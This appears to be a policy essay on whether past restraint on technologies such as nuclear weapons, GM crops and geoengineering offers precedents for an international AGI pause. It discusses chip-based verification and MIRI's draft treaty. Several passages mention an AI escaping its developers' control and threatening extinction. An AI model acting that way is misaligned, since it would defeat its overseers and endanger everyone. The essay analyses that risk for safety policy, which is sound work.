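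Restraint on genetically modified crops may have done more harm in poor countries. Scientists developed "golden rice" around 2000 to supply vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, but a court revoked the approval in 2024. In Europe, restraint is weakening for newer techniques. In December 2025, European negotiators provisionally agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones.

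### Solar geoengineering

Aircraft could cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. Heninger's 2023 study of this idea, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation*, puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which a large country could pay alone. He considers the risks, such as shifts in rainfall, much smaller than those of letting climate change continue. Most climate scientists nevertheless oppose geoengineering.

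Scientists published little on solar geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo with an essay. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult to carry out. A British team planned to spray water from a balloon through a kilometre-long hose, but its funder postponed the test in 2011 and the team later cancelled it. Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people.

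Heninger thinks governments hold back from solar geoengineering because they do not want to use it without knowing the risks, and opponents prevent the experiments that would measure those risks. He wrote in March 2023 that nobody was doing outdoor experiments, but this overlooks Make Sunsets, a start-up that had released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide in Mexico. The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

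The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes the European Union as cautious about reflecting sunlight, but others have become bolder. In 2025, a British government agency announced about £57 million for research, including small outdoor experiments. Climate change will probably get worse, so governments will have more reason to try geoengineering than they have had so far, and it is too early to tell whether the restraint will last.

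### Were they only slowed?

Most of these technologies were slowed or confined to certain countries, and Sandberg concludes that no ban has been watertight. He discusses Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that if science continues, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide. If that is right, restraint can change only when technologies arrive and in what order.

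In *Muddling Along*, Heninger writes that most of the historical evidence is for pauses of about fifty years, which would be plenty of time for alignment research. Heninger also argues that none of these pauses needed a worldwide police state, which some critics expect an AI pause would require. Innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, investors and reliable laws, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, the cluster doesn't usually reappear abroad. One of the critics, Matthew Barnett, accepts that existing institutions might maintain a pause for fifty years but not for a thousand.

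The greater difficulty is that restraint on AGI may have to hold without exception, as DAL argued in comparing it with the NPT. Korzekwa notes that the danger from most technologies grows with the number in use, so two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one. He Jiankui broke a nearly universal rule, but the harm was limited to three children and their families.

### Were they worth having?

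A technology that nobody could sell is easy to give up, so it is weaker evidence that restraint works. This objection is strong for human cloning and applies in part to American nuclear power, which cheap gas would have hurt under any rules. But restraint can also make a technology unprofitable. American reactors were getting cheaper until about 1970, and companies couldn't keep cutting the cost without the practice of building more.

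Grace argues instead that AI likely to destroy its makers is also worthless to them. A reader replied that developers only decide whether to build a system 1 per cent better than the last. They usually build it, and nobody knows which step would be fatal. If 99 laboratories refuse the next step, the hundredth can still take it. This reply seems right about how companies behave, and it means that somebody outside the companies would have to impose the limit, as governments did with nuclear power.

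### Did restraint do harm?

Grace's first example is the FDA's ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She slightly overstates the ban, since American researchers published a small trial in 2004, before the FDA repealed its rule. But the rule did discourage work on a vaccine for decades, after an early trial had seemed to make some children ill.

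Challenge trials for COVID-19 may have been a larger loss. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that they could have brought vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 years of life for each month gained. Britain agreed to spend about $44 million on deliberately infecting young volunteers, as Kahn reported in *U.K. drug trial will deliberately expose young people to coronavirus* (2020), but the first volunteers were not infected until March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

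These cases are evidence that restraint can last even when it does great harm. They also show that public fear does not reliably pick out the most dangerous technology, since Germany closed its nuclear reactors before its coal plants even though coal kills far more people. A commenter on *We can prevent progress* expects AI regulation to slow safety research too, perhaps by more than it slows everything else. Supporters of restraint can reply that the loss from delaying a benefit is limited, unlike the loss from extinction, but that argument requires a substantial risk of extinction, which these cases can't establish.

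### Would a rival have won?

The company Mechanize, which wants to automate all work, argues that countries could restrain nuclear energy because coal and gas were nearly as good. It thinks nobody can forgo a technology that gives "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". In *Technocalvinism*, Drago quotes this argument and objects that it can't be tested, since its supporters can always say that an abandoned technology must not have been decisive. Mechanize and Drago both have a commercial interest in this dispute, as Drago's company promotes AI that assists workers instead of replacing them.

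The historian's best reply is to find useful weapons that states gave up. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but states that already had missiles and hydrogen bombs did not need them. His stronger example is that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Many of those states had a powerful ally to protect them, however, and nobody has proposed equivalent protection for the United States or China.

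Grace questions whether AI is an arms race. In one of her simple games, two rivals choose whether to build, and a rival that builds loses 1 unit. If either builds, there is a chance *p* that everyone dies, in which case each rival loses 10. If they survive and only one has built, it takes 10 from the other.

If its rival refrains, a player can expect 9 − 20*p* from building and 0 from refraining, so it should build only if *p* is below 45 per cent. If its rival builds, it can expect −1 − 10*p* from building and −10 from refraining, so it should build if *p* is below 90 per cent. When *p* is between 45 and 90 per cent, each side does best to copy the other, and both can refrain if each trusts the other to.

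Grace warns that the payoffs are invented. If extinction is ten times as bad as she assumed, the lower threshold falls from 45 to about 8 per cent, which makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. No country that avoided cloning or modified crops had to trust a rival in this way, so those cases are weak evidence of whether the United States and China could do so.

### Successes that nobody remembers

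Maas argues that we underestimate how common restraint is because failures of arms control are memorable, while machines that were never built get little attention. People also tend to assume afterwards that those machines would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, though many still need proper study.

Technologies can also be wrongly counted as held back. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine. A reader replied that batteries were not good enough until recently. Maas is probably right that restraint is more common than it looks, but a long list of abandoned technologies will include many that failed for technical reasons, so his list doesn't yet show how much more common it is.

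### New technologies and entrenched ones

In the comments on Grace's essay, one reader doubted that public worry about AI would achieve much, since stronger worry about climate change had not ended the use of fossil fuels. Another answered that weaker opposition had slowed genetically modified crops. Fossil fuels are built into the economy and expensive to replace, whereas governments could restrict the crops before anyone depended on them. Nuclear power fell between the two, because countries with working plants could still decide against new ones.

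The cases mostly fit this argument. Nobody had to give up cloning or geoengineering, and European farmers had barely started growing genetically modified crops. American farmers who adopted those crops have kept them. Germany is the main exception, since it closed reactors that were working well.

The American nuclear industry is the closest precedent for halting AGI development while keeping today's AI. Construction of new reactors nearly stopped, but existing ones went on supplying about a fifth of the country's electricity for decades. Today's AI systems are entrenched, with more than a billion users in 2026, and a ban on building AGI would leave them in use. AGI itself is not entrenched because nobody has it yet.

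The industry that would build AGI is entrenched, though. The same companies, chips and data centres serve today's customers and train the next model, and investors have paid for them because they expect better models. A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that an AI system can earn back its cost within a few years, much faster than a reactor, so politicians will be less willing to restrict it. AI developers can also often get more out of their existing chips and models with new software, whereas a utility could not make an old reactor far more powerful that way.

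## How far does AI resemble the earlier cases?

Training advanced AI takes scarce chips and large buildings, so its physical needs are closer to those of nuclear weapons than to those of germ weapons. Most of the other comparisons are less encouraging for restraint. AI is worth more money than the technologies in the earlier cases, private companies build it, it improves within months, and nobody has found a clear line between safe systems and dangerous ones. But unlike a bomb, an AI could escape control and threaten the people who built it, which favours restraint.

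The table compares the features that seem to have mattered most in the earlier cases. The entries are rough judgments.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Germ weapons | Poison gas | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Some chemicals, but not chlorine | None, apart from skill | Advanced chips, for now |
| Visible facilities | Mostly | No | Partly | No | Large data centres only |
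| Commercial value | Moderate, from power stations | High for the underlying biology | High for the chemical industry | Little yet | Very high |
| Main developers | Governments | Governments | Governments | University scientists | Private companies |
| Clear line | Yes, an explosion | No, it depends on purpose | Fairly clear in war | Fairly clear, from a list of experiments | None so far |
| Speed of progress | Years | Years | Slow | Fast | Months |
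| Danger to the developer | Accidents and retaliation | Infection | Gas that blows back | Laboratory leaks | Possible loss of control |

### Chips and data centres

Ferguson lists physical limits on the AI race, including the electricity supply and the number of leading chip factories, advanced lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), and elite engineers, whom he puts in the hundreds. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the best chips. Baker points out that uranium and the equipment for processing it are much more widely spread.

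People disagree about how much control the chip supply chain gives anyone. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, September 2025), published by RAND and Perry World House, collects several views. Two contributors, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, think AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials, and note that the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models despite American export controls. Ferguson, however, quotes an estimate from Anthropic that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Both claims could be true, since a rival with far less compute may still build good models. A treaty would use the supply chain mainly to count chips, and the sales records of a few suppliers would help a great deal with that.

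Large data centres are also hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, judges that intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. It adds that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so inspecting a few hundred data centres would not be unprecedented. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden ones using infrared satellite images, documents from companies that supply specialised parts, and social media posts about construction.

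Nuclear material is easier to control than AI in some other ways. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to weapons grade scatter particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker knows of no equivalent for AI. A trained model is also easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, point out that releasing one could undermine controls on hardware, and that the nuclear field has nothing similar.

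### Profits and private developers

Governments had the bomb before there was a nuclear industry to protect, whereas with AI the commercial products came first. The bomb dates from 1945 and, by Ferguson's account, the first nuclear power station opened in 1951. Ferguson notes that if companies invest $9 trillion in AI over five years, they would need $900 billion a year in profit to earn a 10 per cent return. DuPont, by contrast, earned about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs when it accepted limits on them.

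In 1946 most of the people who understood the bomb had worked for a government, whereas most of those who understand advanced AI today work for companies, and governments have little expertise of their own. The American agency for AI standards has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory earns. But he counts only about five serious competitors, and at most a dozen, so a government that wanted to regulate them would know whom to approach.

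### No line as clear as an explosion

A nuclear test is very hard to miss. The test-ban treaty's network of about 300 sensor stations has detected all six of North Korea's known tests, according to Baker. A model in training gives off no comparable signal when it becomes dangerous. A treaty could instead cap the compute used in training, but developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute, so negotiators would have to lower the cap often, since AI improves in a matter of months.

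Governments can sometimes make the military and civilian uses of a technology easy to tell apart when they aren't already. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened underground silos at remote sites, while space rockets stood above ground and used liquid fuel, so anyone with a satellite could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to do something similar by forming a "cartel" that would give military AI distinct hardware, safety rules or digital watermarks.

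Arms control agreements that restrict military systems and permit civilian ones could help to limit AI weapons. But they would do little about an AGI that escapes control, because they would permit a company's civilian AGI.

### What inspectors would see, and what else they would learn

States often refuse inspections even when they would like the other side to be inspected. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, builds on Coe and Vaynman's explanation of this as a trade-off between transparency and security. The problem develops in steps:

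1. Two rivals consider a limit, and each needs to be able to catch the other's cheating before it does serious harm. They need little access to count battleships, and much more if one secret weapon could change the balance of power.
2. Each side uses what it can already see from outside, for example by satellite. This adds no new risk, because it would be watching anyway.
3. If that is not enough, it asks to send inspectors or install instruments, and the other side has to consent.
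4. Once inside, inspectors learn more than whether the host is complying. Sometimes this is unavoidable, since a list of missile bases is also a list of targets. Sometimes it is extra, as when an inspector who came to look at one ship looks round the whole naval base.
5. The host weighs this loss against what it would gain from the limit, and may decide that an arms race is safer.

A treaty is possible only if the access needed to catch cheating in time is no more than the host can allow without putting itself in danger. This has to be true for every country that the others need to inspect. Two rivals may therefore both be better off with a limit and still find no level of inspection that both can accept, which Coe and Vaynman think is why arms control is rare.

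For AI, the amount of access depends on what the treaty asks inspectors to establish:

| What inspectors want to know | What they would need to see | What else they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Addresses of data centres, and sales records | Targets for sabotage or attack |
| Whether anyone has moved them | Entrances, cameras and serial numbers | How much compute the host has |
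| What the chips are doing | Logs of their activity | How much the host is training, and when |
| Whether a model is dangerous | The model, and perhaps its code and training data | Valuable trade secrets, military uses and weaknesses |

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because the same systems are used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. IAEA inspectors in nuclear power stations learned little about the host country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors examining a leading AI model might learn about both the host's military and its industry. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would not work for such models whatever the political conditions.

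That conclusion seems too strong for a treaty that needs only the first two or three rows of the table. The argument is mainly about access to algorithms and training data, which inspectors might not need if the rule were about how many chips a country has or whether they are switched on. It applies much better to a treaty that lets development continue once somebody has judged the next model safe.

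Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safety cases would be harder to share with an international regulator than with a domestic one. A company can show its safety case to a domestic regulator that keeps it confidential, as aircraft makers do. An international regulator would presumably employ people from rival countries, and the United States would expect anything it showed them to reach the Chinese government. A complete halt would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to examine a new model. Oppenheimer's group had a similar reason for wanting to forbid national uranium mines. A stricter treaty may therefore be easier to verify, though governments would have to give up more.

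Instruments that collect less can also ease the trade-off. Warhead verification researchers have developed "zero-knowledge" methods, which can confirm that two objects are the same without revealing what either looks like. But the host has to believe that an instrument collects only what the treaty allows, and the other side may have to explain how the instrument works to prove this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* is fairly pessimistic about new technology because better sensors and AI analysis make inspection more useful for espionage as well as more effective, so states may be less willing to accept it.

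### Baker's case for verification

Baker's 2023 study is the most careful argument that states could handle these problems. It covers only training AI on thousands of specialised chips and assumes the chips would have built-in mechanisms to help inspectors, such as a log that shows if anyone has tampered with it. Baker identified three main obstacles and looked for a nuclear agreement that had overcome something at least as difficult.

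Secrecy was the most serious concern about inspections. Almost every country has told the IAEA where its nuclear power facilities are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Countries allowed inspectors near secret centrifuges, and the two superpowers allowed them near warheads, with precautions such as escorting them everywhere. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. An IAEA report found no substantiated case in which the agency had leaked confidential information.

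Baker estimated that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be lower than, or very roughly similar to, the cost states already accept for nuclear inspections. The remaining obstacle was the lack of legal authority and precedent, so he advised states to start with a limited system and expand it.

Baker concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those states had managed with nuclear weapons. Someone would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them, and states would have to set up a limited verification system before they needed a strong one. Baker called these "tall orders". He did not ask whether governments would want a treaty. He did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

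Baker's evidence about nuclear inspection is good but incomplete. The strongest system for each kind of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors did fail, most seriously in Iraq, and nobody can count the violations that remain secret. Baker gives a reason to think there are few. A state usually wants others to know about its bomb, since an unknown weapon deters nobody. This reason would not apply to a secret AI project, which could be useful without anyone else knowing.

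### What researchers have learned since 2023

Researchers have made plans for physical inspection much more detailed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data centre entrances as highly feasible within two years. The idea comes from the START treaty, and most data centres already have the fences and cameras it would need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows the IAEA's practice of checking a building against its plans, in this case to make sure it has no hidden rooms full of chips.

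*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to protect trade secrets by inspecting only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Fairly small samples could be enough. If someone had tampered with 1 per cent of the racks in a large data centre, checking 300 at random would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

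A treaty that counts chips is much closer to being practical than one that limits what models can do, because models are much harder to judge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour by an AI model before it happens, and researchers who study the inner workings of models have not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

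Chip counts also become less informative as software improves. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading countries paused while a secret project with a tenth of their compute kept improving its software at that rate, the project would need a little over three halvings, or about 27 months, to catch up. With a hundredth of their compute, it would need about four and a half years. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the first project might need anywhere from about a year and a half to nearly four years. Plutonium is different because designers can reduce the amount a bomb needs only down to a physical minimum.

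A pause would probably slow this progress, since researchers need compute to test their ideas, though AI that does research could speed it up again. Carlsmith doubts that one country could ever be sure that another had no secret research on algorithms, and he thinks the surveillance needed to find out would itself be dangerous. He still thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building an AI capable of ending the world, but he considers a pause of several decades much less likely to hold.

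### A technology that may destroy its owner

A state gains protection and prestige from building a bomb, but if it builds an AI it can't control, it may destroy itself along with everyone else. Shulman and Armstrong recognised this in 2011, when they wrote that the danger would come during development. In principle this makes restraint easier, because a government would have a selfish reason to stop even if nobody was checking.

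In a simple example from Carlsmith, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country should rush too, because rushing would lower the risk and the country might win.

The answer can change when the rival holds back. Suppose a world the country controls is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. Rushing is worth 0.5, while holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a world that neither side controls. The country should hold back if it values that shared world at more than about 0.56. Some versions of Grace's game are what game theorists call a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each player does best to cooperate if the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a common model of arms races, each does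 better by cheating whatever the other does.

The earlier cases give this argument only modest support. Most states gave up germ weapons, which could infect the attacker's own troops, and gas, which the wind could blow back. But neither was as useful as AI is expected to be, and the Soviet government continued its germ weapons programme even after the deaths at Sverdlovsk. Unlike those deaths, an uncontrolled AGI would threaten the leaders themselves, but this would restrain them only if they believed it.

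### If leaders do not believe it

If leaders instead thought that rushing carried a 5 per cent risk of extinction and mutual restraint carried none, rushing while the rival held back would be worth 0.95. They would then hold back only if they thought a shared world almost as good as victory. Leaders who valued a shared world less than that, and who expected to win, would prefer a race to a treaty, even one with perfect inspections. Carlsmith notes that this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would like a binding agreement. In his original example, one government with these preferences would be enough to start a race, since the other would then do better by rushing too.

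A treaty would then have to appeal to other fears, such as terrorism or a rival's dominance. Baker notes that governments negotiated nuclear inspections after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some of AI's dangers are still speculative. An AI accident that harmed many people without killing everyone might change governments' minds, but nobody can count on that happening.

Leaders might also believe in AI's power without believing that it could escape control. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect from AGI, whether or not they are right. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other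 nations' survival.

In June 2026 Ferguson compared America's lead in AI to its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, and warned that Beijing might soon try to take control of Taiwan and its chip factories, before China fell further behind. This fear led him to propose a deal between the two governments. He also says the United States showed striking self-restraint during its atomic monopoly, and doubts that China expects the same today. But that monopoly was never a decisive advantage, so the restraint was less striking than he suggests.

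James Fearon, another contributor to the volume, thinks AGI would not let any country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off the internet, and the attacker could never test its plan in realistic conditions. If governments accepted this, they would have less to fear from coming second and less reason to race. They would still not be protected from an AI that its own makers could not control.

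The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because the long period before AGI leaves governments guessing about each other's abilities. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Brundage's argument is more convincing if the main risk is an accident. Openness would reduce the guessing Kreps worries about, but competition gives governments a reason to keep secrets.

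### What a poor analogy can teach

Hatz's review of 43 works covers four subjects: the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works agree on many of the differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is largely software, it advances faster, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Critics usually treat these differences as reasons to drop the comparison.

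Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not alike. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how rivals behave. It also makes radical proposals respectable and helps people spot policies that are likely to fail, which they do by looking at how the technologies differ. For example, many writers concluded that inspectors could not track AI software as they track uranium, so some of them looked for something physical to track instead and settled on chips.

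One reviewed work, by Stafford and colleagues, combined a model of an arms race with a model of companies racing for a patent. It found that spending on safety can sometimes increase total risk, because developers are encouraged to release immature systems sooner. A simple comparison with the Cold War would probably not have revealed this effect.

Hatz is right that an analogy can produce good ideas without being accurate, but a good idea still needs separate evidence that it will work. Her method also somewhat favours the comparison, because she included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, and most of their authors had already decided that the comparison was worth making. She also notes that the most useful precedent changes as AI develops. Early works often studied the 1940s, while more recent ones look at the NPT and later treaties. By the time scholars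 have studied one period properly, another may be more relevant.

### Few cases, chosen to make a point

Even a fair sample of past attempts at restraint would be weak evidence about the odds for AI. If four of eight randomly chosen attempts had succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 16 to 84 per cent. The real cases are also not independent, since the United States and the Soviet Union took part in most of the nuclear ones.

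Nobody in this debate has picked cases at random. If 12 of 40 serious attempts at restraint had succeeded, a sceptic could accurately list four failures and an optimist ten successes, but neither list would show that the success rate was 30 per cent.

There are also too few cases to tell which features matter most. The table at the start of this section lists seven features. If each could only be present or absent, there would be 128 combinations, and a dozen cases could cover fewer than a tenth of them. Chemical weapons differ from nuclear weapons in military value, visibility and several other ways, so comparing their histories can't isolate the effect of any one feature. Toby Ord notes in one of the works Hatz reviews that nobody can rerun history with a single detail changed.

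This problem affects Baker's method less because he looks for examples rather than rates. One treaty is enough to show that rivals will let inspectors stand next to their warheads. But even if states have overcome each obstacle in some agreement, they may not be able to overcome all of them in the same one. If an AI treaty had a 70 per cent chance of overcoming each of his three obstacles, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a one in three chance of overcoming them all.

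We would learn little from more arms control cases about how a government would act if a technology endangered its own developer. No government has had to decide whether to build something that it believed had an even chance of killing its own people. The Manhattan Project is no guide because its scientists thought the risk was tiny. Whether a government would stop depends on how convincing the evidence of AI's danger is and whether its leaders accept it.

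## How do proposed AI treaties borrow from earlier ones?

Between 2023 and 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went from treating worldwide restraint as hopeless to drafting a treaty for it. MIRI borrowed terms from agreements going back to 1922 and usually tried to make them stricter. The treaty would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments, and neither has shown that it wants one. Other writers have used the same history to argue for a treaty that ends after a few years, or for threats of sabotage instead of a treaty.

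### Why MIRI changed its mind

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike if a country defied the halt. MIRI then changed its strategy. Its new chief executive explained in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (Bourgon, 2024) that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, for example, opened a Senate forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought every other plan was even less likely to succeed.

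By May 2024, MIRI's declared objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide (Duleba, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). Miotti (2023) had already proposed a treaty for this in November 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* proposed a ban on AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of compute.

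MIRI concluded that its own technical research was failing and then turned to earlier treaties for models. Neither of Bourgon's reasons comes from the history of arms control.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear non-proliferation. After 1945 many people feared that if every country got nuclear weapons, someone would eventually use them, so they built a coalition and a system to stop the weapons spreading. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it despite hating each other, because neither country's leaders expected to do well out of a nuclear war. Yudkowsky wants the great powers to treat superintelligence the same way. Under his proposal, if North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, they would tell North Korea to shut it down, and would destroy it with conventional weapons if North Korea refused.

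In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology usually required everyone's consent. A coalition that uses force against holdouts can act without North Korea's consent, but it still needs the United States and China to agree. The non-proliferation system is a weaker precedent for getting that agreement, since it let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear weapons.

Some of MIRI's public arguments describe earlier treaties imprecisely. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for verifying compliance, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification regime.

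### The draft agreement and its precedents

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Most of its fifteen articles come with notes on precedent. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto, and a technical body would handle the daily work. Other countries would join later. Scher and his colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years if both countries did. They therefore want the coalition to stop outsiders as well.

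The table compares the main parts of the draft with the precedents its authors cite. The authors point out some of the weaknesses, and the others are well known.

| Part of the draft | Precedent | Weakness of the precedent | What the draft changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on building superintelligence | Article I of the NPT | Nuclear powers promise only not to help others get the bomb | Members must also prevent the work at home, and may not obstruct reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere |
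| Ban before the technology exists | Protocol on blinding lasers | It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, and allows states to build and test them | Members may not even make significant progress towards superintelligence |
| Ceiling on training | Washington Naval Treaty, and a 1974 limit on the size of underground nuclear tests | Navies improved whatever the limits left out | Officials can lower the ceiling at once, and some research is restricted too |
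| Declared and monitored sites | IAEA safeguards | Iraq built secret plants, and informants had no protection | Members search for hidden chips and offer asylum to people who report them |
| Inspections at short notice | Chemical Weapons Convention | No member requested one in the first 25 years | The host must open the site within 24 hours, but both the United States and China must approve the inspection |
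| Leaving | NPT | North Korea left and tested a bomb | A member gives 12 months' notice and must first give up its large chip clusters |

Scher and colleagues write that precedent shows their plan could be carried out, not that it would be effective. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that states had done similar things "to some extent", but warned against concluding that the treaty would be normal. This is a fair use of single cases, but it means that support for the draft depends mostly on the group's arguments about AI.

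### Limits on training and research

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones would need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

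The draft treaty would set its training limit below what developers have already used, just as the naval powers set limits below what they already had. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. The naval powers scrapped ships to comply, but under the draft, owners could keep running their existing models and do only a little further training on them. The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

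A fixed ceiling on computation would soon become too high. The authors estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and sixteen chips could do in a week what once took them two years. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips.

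The precedents for restricting research are weak. The proposal cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside the government. The act is a domestic law, not a treaty, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it violates freedom of speech. The proposal also cites the Asilomar conference, where scientists deferred some experiments but intended to resume most of them. When states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, they removed a proposed ban on research. A centre set up in 1994 to give Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work is a more encouraging example. The proposal estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview them or pay them to do other work.

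The draft is also dated. In August 2025, its authors thought that people could do little to advance superintelligence by running the models then available, so inspectors would mainly have to look for new training. The best public models have improved greatly since then, so a treaty signed now would probably also have to control what people use existing models for, which the authors say would require more invasive measures.

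### Chips, inspections and the veto

Each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Private companies could still own the chips and use them for permitted work. Gathering the chips together makes them easier to monitor, and easier to disable if a country breaks the treaty.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could not easily sign an AI treaty because China does not recognise it as a state. One proposal cites a useful precedent from nuclear arms control, in which Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

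The proposal also addresses the risk that a country could join the agreement, build up its own chip industry and then leave. It would require both the United States and China to approve any sale of chip-making machines, even to another member.

The draft's terms for short-notice inspections are weaker in one respect than the ones it borrows. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection requested by one member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. Under the draft, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of one of its own sites. Baruch wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters because it would let a great power protect itself in this way.

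The agreement partly makes up for this by placing American and Chinese inspectors at declared sites and relying on each country's spies and satellites. But short-notice inspections would matter most at secret sites. If China suspected there was one in Nevada and the United States refused access, the agreement would give China few peaceful ways to settle the matter.

### Enforcement by sabotage and airstrike

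The NPT sets no penalties. Under the MIRI draft, however, a member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. The member should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review each attack afterwards. Since the council acts only by consensus, the United States and China could each block any criticism of their own attacks.

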